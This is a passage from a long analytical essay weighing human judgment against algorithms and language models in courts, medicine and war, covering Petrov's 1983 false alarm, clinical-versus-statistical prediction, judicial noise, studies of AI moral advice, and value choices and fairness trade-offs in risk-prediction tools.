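The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith drew a similar line in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), when the leading systems were mostly pattern recognisers. He calls what these systems do reckoning. A program that labels a scan "tumour" handles the label without any concern for whether the patient has a tumour. Smith thinks judgment requires a commitment to getting the world right and taking responsibility for what follows. He describes judgment as dispassionate, so it requires care about the truth and other people rather than strong emotion.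 He does not rule out that a future machine could have it, so he only partly agrees with those who say that moral decisions need human feeling.

The management scholars Christine Moser, Frank den Hond and Dirk Lindebaum worry more about the people who use the machines. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Humans Lose When We Let AI Decide*, they argue that judgment always has a moral side because it draws on imagination, reflection and empathy as well as reasoning. When an organisation replaces judgment with calculation, its members may come to think that "right" means the correct output. Even if every cell in the grid were sensible, a judge in Boone County might stop asking whether twice-monthly check-ins are fair to a man who works nights, and ask only whether the clerk has read the right cell.

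People often decide well about things they have never been through. Surgeons, for example, perform operations they have never had themselves. In Stevenson and Mayson's survey, people who had been in jail put much the same value on a day there as people who hadn't. This counts against the idea that a judge must have suffered what she imposes. But even the respondents who had never been jailed knew what it was like to be frightened or to miss their families, and they could draw on those feelings in a way that a machine without feelings could not.

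A machine without feeling might still give the right answers. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser reported in 2010 that offenders with psychopathy, who feel little for other people, judged moral dilemmas much as everyone else did. Few people would want such an offender as a judge, usually because they wouldn't trust him when nobody was checking.

### Holding back when the rules permit harm

George Orwell faced a version of the "naked soldier" case in the Spanish Civil War. He had a clear shot at a man running along a trench, but didn't take it because the man was holding up his trousers with both hands and looked too much like a fellow creature. The law permitted Orwell to shoot but didn't require him to. A judge has the same kind of discretion when she shows mercy by giving a lighter sentence than she could.

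Wilson (2025) applies this view to armed forces in *AI, war and (in)humanity*. She argues that emotions restrain violence by prompting empathy and caution, especially where the law is hard to apply. Commanders must distinguish fighters from civilians and weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and neither task can be reduced to a formula. She cites the philosopher Jeff McMahan's view that combatants should feel deep inhibitions about attacking non-combatants, and doubts that an algorithm could ever reproduce these inhibitions. She accepts military AI as a tool under human control, and her longer article, *AI, War & (In)humanity*, proposes humanity as a criterion for deciding when to use it.

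Wilson admits that emotion also leads soldiers to take revenge and to be cruel. Greipl (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, observes that supporters of autonomous weapons point to the absence of anger, fear and rage, while critics point to the absence of empathy and compassion. Each side has picked the emotions that support its case. Wilson answers that AI systems are so opaque that their behaviour is arguably no more predictable than a person's. But an army can measure how often a system errs without being able to explain why, and her case depends on how often soldiers hold back compared with how often they lash out.

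Good figures on that are scarce. The American officer S. L. A. Marshall claimed in 1947 that no more than a quarter of infantrymen in combat fired their weapons. Many writers have taken this as proof of a natural reluctance to kill, but historians later found no sign that he had collected the data.

Compassion is harder for an officer who approves targets from a list of coordinates, since Slovic's experiments suggest that concern fades when people see numbers instead of a person. Digital Watch's *The AI soldier and the ethics of war* warns that even a soldier at the front may become detached from killing when he views it through a head-mounted display. In *Role of emotions in responsible military AI*, van Diggelen, Metcalfe and colleagues (2023) conclude that everyone in the decision-making chain needs an appropriate level of emotional involvement, and suggest designing systems to support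 it. If they are right, an army that keeps a person in the chain but shows him only a score preserves little of the restraint that Wilson wants to protect.

Restraint may matter most when superiors order a massacre. A massacre usually needs many people, and some of them may refuse. A thousand machines running the same software will all respond to the order in the same way, and whoever controls the software decides whether they carry it out.

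### Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off in a bunker near Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was monitoring the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The computer reported an American missile launch, then four more, and rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". According to BBC News' *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), his instructions were to rely on the computer readouts and report any strike. He instead reported a malfunction to headquarters. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the satellite had detected sunlight reflected off high clouds above a missile base in Montana.

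The incident has become a standard example of human feeling overruling a machine. Much of what Petrov said about it, though, concerns evidence.

- He had learned in training that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, as Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, recounts, and the screen showed five.
- The radar operators saw nothing. Radar would detect missiles only some time after launch, but he trusted it more than the satellites.
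- The alert had passed 28 or 29 separate checks, which struck him as suspiciously clean.
- He knew the software well. Russia Matters describes him as an engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning it, and says the system had entered service before it was fully ready.

The number of missiles alone could change an officer's conclusion, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that on hearing the siren, the officer thinks a real attack is ten times as likely as a fault, and that a real attack would appear as only five missiles one time in a hundred, while a fault would do so half the time. Five missiles are then fifty times as likely to appear in a fault as in an attack, so the odds move from ten to one in favour of an attack to five to one against. A machine given sensible figures would reach the same conclusion without any feeling. The Soviet repair also concerned prediction.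 The next year, according to Forden and colleagues, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a different angle.

Petrov's accounts conflict. In the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he says he had no time to think about starting a world war and "had to decide how reliable the information sent by the computer was". In an interview a year later, which appears in GBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017), he says he told himself that he would not be the cause of World War III, and that something told him the people across the ocean were "just like me" and probably didn't want war. In an earlier remark, which Sweeney repeats in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (2022), he combines feeling with reasoning about the attack, saying that he had "a funny feeling in my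 gut" and that people don't start a war with only five missiles.

The gut feeling could have been the expertise of someone who knew the system's faults and quickly recognized one. Even his sympathy for the Americans served partly as evidence, because "they probably don't want war" is an estimate of what the other side will do.

Prediction doesn't fully explain Petrov's decision, however. He put the chance of a real attack at about 50%. Because a real attack and a false alarm were about equally likely, the threshold rule for treating a patient implies that he should report a strike only if a true warning would do more good than a false one would do harm. By reporting a malfunction, Petrov acted as though the harm would be greater. That is a moral judgment, and a reasonable one, because a warning might have helped his country to retaliate but could not have stopped the missiles. His statements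 don't settle whether he made it out of horror at the thought of killing millions or simply held the view.

Petrov's motive would be easier to judge if the screen had shown five hundred missiles and the radar had confirmed them. An officer moved by compassion might still have refused to pass on the warning, while one who was only checking the computer would have reported an attack. Petrov denied being a pacifist, and he saw himself as different from his colleagues because he alone had a civilian education. He was also several layers below anyone who could order a launch. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces whom Korducki interviewed, says that the leadership would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before firing. The case is good evidence for having someone who understands a warning system check its output, but much weaker evidence that only moral feeling could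 have caught the mistake.

### If a machine made the same choices

The claim about restraint would fail if a machine with no feelings made the same choices as a good person, in strange cases as well as familiar ones. A man in the sights of a gun needs the shooter not to fire, and a machine that held its fire would protect him as well as Orwell did. The machine would also have to refuse whatever the good person would refuse, including lawful but cruel orders, and keep refusing when its owners wanted to change it. Armies may not want to buy such a machine. That is a serious practical reason to keep soldiers, but it depends on what armies want, not on any need for feeling.

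The psychological claim would still hold for people even if a machine chose well without feeling. Damasio's patients would still choose badly, and Slovic's donors would still give more to Rokia. The machine would be a counterexample only to the further inference that, because people need feeling to choose well, anything that chooses well must feel.

The claim about understanding would survive in part. Someone who values understanding because it leads to better choices would no longer have a reason to insist on it. Smith could even take the machine's success in unfamiliar cases as a sign that it had acquired judgment. Weizenbaum's objection would stand, because he had always accepted that a computer might reach correct verdicts. On his view, a defendant deserves a judge who knows what it is to lose a year of one's life, much as a widow wants condolences from someone who is actually sorry.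 But if the human judge makes more mistakes than the machine, insisting on a judge who understands jail would mean that some people go there needlessly.

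## The view that machines should take on more of the judgment

People who want machines to take on more of the judgment start from the mistakes that human judges make. They argue that experts given identical facts disagree with each other and with their own earlier judgments, often because of tiredness or anger unrelated to the case, and that a machine that treated like cases alike would be fairer. Their oldest evidence concerns simple formulas that output a score. Until the past few years, researchers could not test machines that produce moral verdicts and written arguments for them.

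### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of using the information in a person's file. An expert could read it and form an impression, or a clerk could put the facts into a formula. For a fair comparison, Meehl required that both have the same information and that researchers test the formula on cases they had not used to build it. In about twenty studies, on matters such as who would break parole, the formula nearly always predicted at least as well as the expert. In a 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that later studies had "tended overwhelmingly to come out in the same way".

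William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies in 2000. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. The formulas' average advantage was small, about 10% in accuracy or 0.12 standard deviations. But even when the two are equally accurate, the formula is preferable in practice because it costs much less than a psychiatrist.

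Meehl accepted that an expert sometimes knows a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. But experts tend to think they have found such exceptions more often than they actually have.

Much of the older evidence on offenders was weak. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues found that two thirds of the studies behind earlier reviews dated from the 1980s or before, and that 89% had serious limitations. Many compared risk assessment tools with court or administrative decisions, which depend on more than a forecast of reoffending. In *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025) therefore pooled only direct comparisons, from 31 studies with 45,673 judgments of risk. The tools still predicted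 violent, sexual and general offending better than unstructured judgment did.

A tool can beat people at this task without being very accurate. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) cite a review of six pretrial tools that scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a standard measure. The score is the chance that a tool ranks a random person who goes on to offend above a random person who doesn't, so guessing at random would score 0.5. They also describe direct comparisons between machines and judges as mixed.

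Doctors seem to do better against formulas than parole boards do. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that formulas for diagnosis were rarely superior to clinical judgment, and that formulas that missed fewer illnesses generally also cleared fewer healthy patients. Doctors may do better because they can examine the patient and often learn soon afterwards whether the diagnosis was right.

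An experiment by Lewis Goldberg in 1970 suggests why formulas sometimes judge more accurately than people. Twenty-nine clinicians had used personality-test scores to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's answers, so each formula reflected only that clinician's habits. The formula usually diagnosed patients more accurately than the clinician did, because it weighted the test scores the same way for every patient.

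### The argument from noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, gave this inconsistency a name. Noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case, whether two judges differ or one judge differs between Monday and Wednesday. Kahneman (2021), in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’*, uses a bathroom scale to distinguish it from bias. A scale that reads too high on average is biased, and a scale that shows a different weight each time is noisy. The two add up in a simple way:

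average squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias here is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. By this measure, a judge whose errors average zero but have a standard deviation of two years does as much harm as one whose sentences are always two years too long.

Researchers can measure noise without knowing the right answer, so they can measure it in sentencing, where nobody can look up the right sentence. Kahneman describes a 1981 study in which 208 US federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 hypothetical cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by more than three and a half years on average.

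Judges may not try very hard when they read a short description and nothing is at stake. Andrzej Uhl and Justin Pickett avoided that problem in *Noise in judicial decision‐making*, published in December 2025, by using a Polish examination for people starting careers as judges. The 232 candidates had six and a half hours to read a court file of over 100 pages, pass sentence and justify it, and their careers depended on the result. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, 54% gave the offender a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. For the same theft, some would have fined him the price of six Big Macs and others would have jailed him for four months. Sitting judges might agree more than candidates do, but inattention does not plausibly explain these differences.

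Judges' sentences may differ partly because the judges disagree on principle. One judge may want above all to deter thieves, while another wants to keep people out of prison. The reason for the disagreement makes little difference to the defendant, because his sentence depends on which judge he gets. But a machine can end a disagreement of principle only by applying one side's answer to everybody, and someone has to choose that answer.

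### The case against feeling

Supporters of this view think feeling is one of the main causes of noise. Their best-known evidence comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which examined 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards. The boards granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after a food break. The paper suggests that tired judges refuse requests because refusing is easier.

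Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied that the cases didn't come in random order. Prisoners without lawyers usually went last, and they were less likely to win parole anyway. Danziger and colleagues answered that the decline remained after they allowed for lawyers. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, then showed that scheduling alone could produce the decline. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. If a judge has five minutes left and won't start a case she can't finish, only 12% of favourable cases will fit, compared with 46% of unfavourable ones. The last slots before lunch therefore go mostly to refusals, even if she is fair and not hungry. In Glöckner's simulation, a judge who made no errors produced a drop about as steep as the real one. Hunger may still have a small effect, but the original figures don't measure its size.

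The study of football defeats has a better design. In *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, Eren and Mocan (2018) studied 9,234 young first offenders in Louisiana, where Louisiana State University's football team has an intense following. They used betting odds to identify games that the team was expected to win but lost. In the week after such a loss, judges gave sentences about 32 days longer, or 6% of the average. The effect was stronger among judges with bachelor's degrees from that university, and it fell mostly on black defendants. Unexpected wins had no clear effect, and neither did other teams' games.

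The study's main weakness is that its data include only 14 unexpected defeats. Given the margin of error, the effect could be anywhere from about 6 to 58 days. The defeats also didn't change whether a judge chose custody or probation, and since roughly three quarters of the young people received probation, many of the extra days were probably not spent in custody. Legal scholars still cite both studies, and *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a rebuttal to the parole study but not to the football study.

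Researchers have reported many other influences of this kind. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) cites work in which a 10°F rise in temperature cut favourable decisions by 6.55%. But *Judge AI* (2026) points out that scholars have learned much more about which irrelevant factors influence judges than about how strong those influences are.

Anger is the emotion that causes most concern in war. Post, Slovic and McDermott report in *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War* (Georgetown Journal of International Affairs) that 89% of a military sample expected to feel high levels of anger after a serious attack on the United States, while 29% expected high levels of fear. Anger makes people underestimate risks and take more of them, whereas fear tends to make them cautious. The respondents were guessing how they would feel about an imaginary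 attack, so the survey is weak evidence about what a president or general would do.

The same article describes an experiment about a war with Iran that the United States was expected to win without nuclear weapons. When the researchers added the option of a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians to one that would kill two million, 37.4% of respondents changed their preference, and more of them became willing to use a nuclear weapon. Post and colleagues want more time, compulsory dissent and more vivid descriptions of the deaths, but they don't conclude that a machine should decide. The vivid descriptions would add feeling to the decision.

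### Robots without revenge, commanders without intuition

In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued for giving machines more of the judgment in war. He cited a 2006 US Army survey in which fewer than half of soldiers and marines in Iraq agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About one in ten admitted mistreating them, and angry soldiers were roughly twice as likely to have done so. Arkin reasoned that a robot would not kill to avenge a friend, and that it could hold fire until it had confirmed that a man was armed, because it would not need to shoot first to save itself.

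Arkin designed a component called an ethical governor, which would check each proposed attack against the laws of war and block any that broke them. His standard was fewer violations than human soldiers commit, not perfection. He also gave the design an artificial version of guilt, a number that rises when an attack does more damage than expected. As the number grows, the system shuts down weapons. Arkin evidently thought that some emotions serve a useful function, and that engineers could build that function into a machine that doesn't feel them.

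The governor can check only the facts it receives. If the robot mistakes a farmer's rake for a rifle, it will kill a civilian while following a lawful rule. The governor also needs a figure for how many civilian deaths a military gain can justify, and the law doesn't supply one. Arkin's argument is therefore stronger on revenge killings than on honest mistakes. It also doesn't address Wilson's point about restraint, since the man holding up his trousers was a lawful target.

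Gerras and Hill, the two US Army War College professors who wrote that the brain is "made of meat", apply the argument to commanders. Their editors introduced the article as a prediction that military AI would surpass even the most experienced commanders, but Gerras and Hill don't go that far. They wrote it in September 2024, according to War Room's *Beyond Intuition*, before any of today's leading models existed.

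Gerras and Hill's best argument is that war does not meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition. War is unpredictable, officers get little practice at it, and feedback arrives late or not at all. Officers who make the worst mistakes may also die before they can learn from them, a risk that software does not face. But if wars are too rare and varied to train an officer, they also provide little data to train a machine. Gerras and Hill reply that newer systems can learn from very few examples. That is true of many tasks, but they give no evidence that it is true of commanding an army.

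They also doubt that supervision can work, and one of them told War Room, "If we slow the AI to human speed, we're going to lose." Their colleagues Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf disagree. In War Room's *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, they draw on repeated war games to warn that machines can rush people into decisions that succeed tactically but fail strategically. An article in Military Strategy Magazine uses other War College experiments to question whether language models are ready for high-level planning.

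### How well language models reason about morality

Arkin's robot would apply rules that people had written down, but a language model can produce a moral verdict on a case that no written rule covers, and people often rate its moral reasoning and advice highly. In 2024 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues showed 299 American adults moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without saying which was which. Participants rated the model's reasoning higher on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness. In a harder test in 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah in The Ethicist, his *New York Times* column. Americans rated the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

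Fluency might explain these ratings. A reader with no independent way of telling good moral advice from bad will tend to reward an answer that is clear, balanced and kind, and language models are very good at writing such answers. Flattery doesn't explain the ratings, because the participants were reading about other people's problems.

Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder looked for errors instead of asking for ratings. In a 2025 paper they gave people and several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same dilemmas and varied the wording. The models' answers favoured inaction more than people's did. Most models also tended to answer "no", whatever the question. A model with that bias will advise against an act when asked whether to do it, but in favour of the same act when asked whether to refrain. The evidence suggested that the fault comes from the training that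 turns a raw model into a chatbot, so developers may be able to remove it.

The moral effect of a preference for inaction depends on the setting. In a targeting cell it would hold back attacks, but in a bail hearing it could favour release or continued detention, depending on which the model treats as the default.

Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the scores are out of date. The method is still useful, because anyone can reword a dilemma and see whether a new model changes its verdict. It also shows that a language model can give two answers to the same question. Many people assume that machines are free of such noise, as older systems based on formulas were. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* lists other faults that researchers have found when models grade written work, such as favouring longer answers and deferring to authority. It notes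 that the effect of such faults in legal cases was largely unexplored.

### Helping people apply their own values

One proposal would use machines to make people more consistent by their own standards, a middle course between leaving judgment to people and handing it over to machines. Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu described such an "artificial moral adviser" in 2018. The user tells the program what matters to her and how much. The program gathers more facts than she could, works out which option best fits her principles and recommends it. She can change the principles or reject the advice.

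A program could also learn the values from people's choices. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua Skorburg have proposed this for kidney transplants. People compare pairs of imaginary patients, and a model estimates how much weight they give to features such as age. The same people also say which features should not count, so that researchers can remove them. A surgeon choosing between two patients at three in the morning could then use the model to check whether her choice differs from the one she would defend when rested.

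Goldberg's formulas give this idea some support, since they improved on clinicians by applying the clinicians' own habits consistently. But Goldberg could check each diagnosis against the patient's actual condition. There is no such check for values, so the adviser can offer only consistency. Suppose a bail judge normally detains people whose chance of a new arrest is above 30%, but detains three men at 15% on the Monday after a football defeat. A program that points this out helps both her and the men. But if she departs from her record because she has just learned how dangerous the local jail is, or how much harm a certain crime does, following the same warning would mean repeating an old mistake. The program can detect that she has departed from her record, but she has to decide whether she was right to do so.

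Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers objected in 2020 that the user of Giubilini and Savulescu's system has too little to do after entering her principles. They prefer a machine that, like Socrates, asks her for reasons and points out contradictions without recommending anything. Language models have made such a machine easy to build. It would be too slow for an air-defence crew, but a judge deciding on a sentence could use it.

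### Objections to handing judgment over

Critics can accept the evidence on noise and still reject the remedy, because a single program used in every court would repeat the same mistake everywhere, while harsh and lenient judges err in opposite directions. Suppose 1,000 people each deserve five years in prison. Human judges give half of them three years and half of them seven, while a machine gives everybody six. The judges have no bias and a noise of 2, so their average squared error is 4. The machine has a bias of 1 and no noise, so its average squared error is 1, which makes it better than the judges by this measure.

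Yet the judges and the machine both impose 1,000 undeserved years of prison. The judges add two years for 500 people, and the machine adds one year for everyone. The machine scores better because squaring makes one two-year error count as much as four one-year errors. Many people would agree that concentrating the harm on fewer people is worse, but that is a view about fairness, and it is built into the formula before anyone looks at a case.

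An error shared across a machine's decisions is easier to correct once someone notices it, because a developer can change one number, while retraining a thousand judges would take far longer. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023) describes experiments in which people were less outraged when a machine discriminated than when a person did. It also cites a German survey about predicting loan defaults and reoffending, in which people thought human experts were wrong 20% to 30% of the time but demanded an error rate below 10% from machines. The public may therefore insist that machines make few mistakes but worry less about which people those mistakes harm.

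Another objection is that a machine can agree with people's moral verdicts without understanding the reasons for them. A model that has read thousands of discussions of the trolley problem can repeat the usual answer. If it understands the reasons, it should change its verdict when a morally important fact changes, but not when only the wording does. The models that Cheung and colleagues tested changed their verdicts when only the wording changed. Supporters can fairly reply that people do this too, as the football study suggests, and that a later model might not. Such a model would still not answer Weizenbaum's objection, which never depended on machines getting verdicts wrong.

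The most serious gap in this research is that it has not measured whether decisions are just. Every study that Meehl and Grove counted had an outcome to check, such as whether a prisoner broke parole. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose to review risk assessment partly because reoffending gives a fairly clear benchmark, while the legal correctness of a decision does not. The seventy years of evidence in favour of formulas is therefore evidence about prediction. Ratings of moral advice measure what readers approve of, and studies of noise show that some judges must be wrong without showing which. A program that sent every thief in the Polish examination to prison for four months would have eliminated the noise, but that would not be evidence that four months was just.

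## The view that prediction and judgment cannot be separated

Supporters of the fourth view argue that a tool cannot forecast whether a thief will reoffend without taking a moral position, because developers make value judgments while they build the prediction. They hold this even though reoffending, unlike the justice of a four-month prison sentence, seems to be a plain matter of fact. The best-known early version of the argument is about scientists, and most of the modern evidence concerns statistical models that output a score.

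### Accepting a hypothesis

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People want a great deal of evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Statistical tests involve the same choice. A scientist who tests at the usual 5% level accepts that when there is no real effect, she will still report one about one time in twenty, and mathematics alone cannot determine whether that risk is acceptable.

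The standard reply is that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to accept. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, gave the example of a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. The same test results could justify injecting pet monkeys but not children. A single verdict of safe or unsafe would serve either the doctor or the vet badly, so the scientist should give both of them the probability. The economists separate prediction from judgment in much the same way.

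Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%. Jeffrey answered that she need not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, since textbooks state the laws of electrodynamics without attaching a probability to them.

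A risk score does part of what Jeffrey wanted. Two counties can use the same Public Safety Assessment scores with different release grids, just as the doctor and the vet could use the same probability. But the assessment gives each defendant one of six levels instead of a probability, and a yes-or-no flag for violence, so its developers decided how much evidence is enough. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of how they have to report their results.

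Somebody must also decide whether a tool is accurate enough to use. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies Rudner's argument to a contest in which researchers tried, with poor results, to predict how families' lives would turn out. Governments may end up with less effective policies if people wrongly conclude that such outcomes are almost unpredictable, and may waste money and harm those they meant to help if people wrongly conclude that the outcomes are highly predictable.

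Jeffrey's reply also takes the hypothesis as given, although someone has to choose it. Rudner thought that pointing to this choice was a weak argument for his own side, because critics could answer that choosing a problem comes before science and is not part of it. That answer may keep value judgments out of the scientific method, but a patient whose treatment depends on a score is affected in the same way whether the value judgment came before the calculation or during it.

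### Cost as a stand-in for need

The best evidence that this choice matters comes from American hospitals. Many run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments, and use commercial software to find the patients who need this help most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if the software scored them in the top 3%.

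The software did not use race, but among patients with scores at that cut-off, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. The developers had trained the model to predict what each patient would cost in the following year, and it did this well for both groups. But at the same number of illnesses, black patients cost $1,801 less a year because they received less care. The model therefore underestimated black patients' need for care relative to white patients', even though its cost forecasts were accurate. Replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it until the gap in illness closed would raise the black share of the group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

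Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way on the same kind of records, changing only what each one predicted.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
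| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predict all these outcomes reasonably well, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the problem. Cost was also a defensible outcome to predict, since one aim of the programme was to save money. To choose between the rows, someone has to decide whether the programme is for the patients who cost the most or the patients who are sickest.

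Doctors reviewed patients with scores above the 55th percentile and had more information about them, so they could have corrected for this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were black. Picking at random among patients with the same score would have given 18.3%, while picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. Eligibility rules limited the doctors' choices, and this was one hospital, but the result is a reason not to rely on the person making the final decision to supply a value that the prediction lacks.

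Other predictions have the same gap between what developers measure and what they want to measure. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of recommendation software, whose developers predict clicks because they hope to learn what people prefer, although people often click without thinking.

### Data, errors and thresholds

Choosing which facts a model may use also involves values. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury helped predict strokes. These have little to do with strokes, but they identify people who see doctors often. Such a model may work less well for people who rarely see a doctor.

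Leaving out a sensitive fact such as race can be unfair too. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, imagine a city where half of all arrests of minority residents are false and no arrests of white residents are. A model without data on race has to treat every past arrest as equally strong evidence, so it overstates the risk from minority defendants. If the data include race, the model can learn to give their arrests less weight. Many people would still object to a court using race in this way, and discrimination law sometimes forbids it.

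Developers must also decide how bad the software should count each kind of error as being when they train it. Suppose one scan in a hundred shows a tumour. A program that counts all errors equally can label every scan healthy and be right 99% of the time. If its developers count a missed tumour as fifty times as bad as a false alarm, it will flag any scan with more than about a 2% chance of a tumour. This is the doctor's treatment threshold, but the developers set it before any doctor sees the scan.

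A model that reports probabilities avoids some of this dependence on value judgments. With enough data and a suitable measure of error, its estimates should approach the true frequencies, regardless of how anyone values the outcomes. Value judgments matter again when the model is too simple to fit everyone, because making it more accurate for one group then makes it less accurate for another, and the measure of error determines which group benefits.

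Someone also decides where "high risk" begins. The hospital's cut-off at the top 3% reflects how many nurses it was willing to pay for as much as how ill its patients were. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that in criminal justice, government agencies sometimes set the thresholds, but sometimes the tool's developers set them alone.

### What a better forecast leaves out

A tool can predict one outcome better than a judge and still make worse decisions if the judge was also trying to achieve something else. Economists call this omitted-payoff bias. Suppose a judge and a tool each jail 20 of the same 100 defendants. The people the judge releases commit 14 crimes, one of them violent. The people the tool would release commit 10, three of them violent. The tool's decisions lead to four fewer crimes. But if a violent crime is five times as bad as any other, the judge's decisions lead to 13 + 5 =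 18 units of harm and the tool's to 7 + 15 = 22.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) examined this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of bail. In their simulation, a model cut crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people. They also checked other outcomes that judges might care about. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the model could achieve such gains while jailing a smaller percentage of African-Americans and Hispanics. These results address the problem well for the payoffs that the researchers could measure.

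Bail is a favourable case for separating prediction from judgment because the law limits judges to considering little except the risks of flight and crime. Sentencing is harder because a judge may give a shorter sentence to an offender who is remorseful or was less to blame than his accomplice, and a forecast of reoffending doesn't measure remorse or blame. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also note that many direct comparisons of people and machines use volunteers recruited online, who read a short description and earn more for better predictions. These experiments remove the omitted payoffs by giving everyone the same single goal, so they test prediction fairly but are a poor guide to who would sentence better.

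### Two measures of fairness

In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, explain that the two sides were using different definitions of fairness. Northpointe was using calibration, while ProPublica was using equal error rates, which researchers call equalised odds. Except in special cases, no tool can satisfy both definitions when the outcome is more common in one group than in the other.

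In an invented example, Group A and Group B have 100 people each, and a tool scores each person's risk of reoffending as high or low. In both groups, 60% of people with a high score reoffend and 10% of people with a low score do, so the tool is calibrated.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 40 | 20 |
| High scores | 60, of whom 36 reoffend | 20, of whom 12 reoffend |
| Low scores | 40, of whom 4 reoffend | 80, of whom 8 reoffend |
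| High scores among those who don't reoffend | 24 of 60, or 40% | 8 of 80, or 10% |
| Low scores among those who do reoffend | 4 of 40, or 10% | 8 of 20, or 40% |

Someone in Group A who would never reoffend is four times as likely to get a high score as someone in Group B who would never reoffend. Suppose the developers change the tool so that both error rates are 25% in each group. In Group A, 45 people now score high and 30 of them reoffend (67%). In Group B, 35 score high and 15 reoffend (43%). A high score no longer indicates the same chance of reoffending in both groups.

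The general reason is a short formula:

odds that a high scorer reoffends = odds in the whole group × (share of reoffenders scored high ÷ share of others scored high)

Equal error rates make the part in brackets the same for both groups. The overall odds are 40 to 60 in Group A and 20 to 80 in Group B, so the result must differ. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool makes no mistakes. Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that the conflict also applies to human predictions, so returning to unaided judges would not avoid it.

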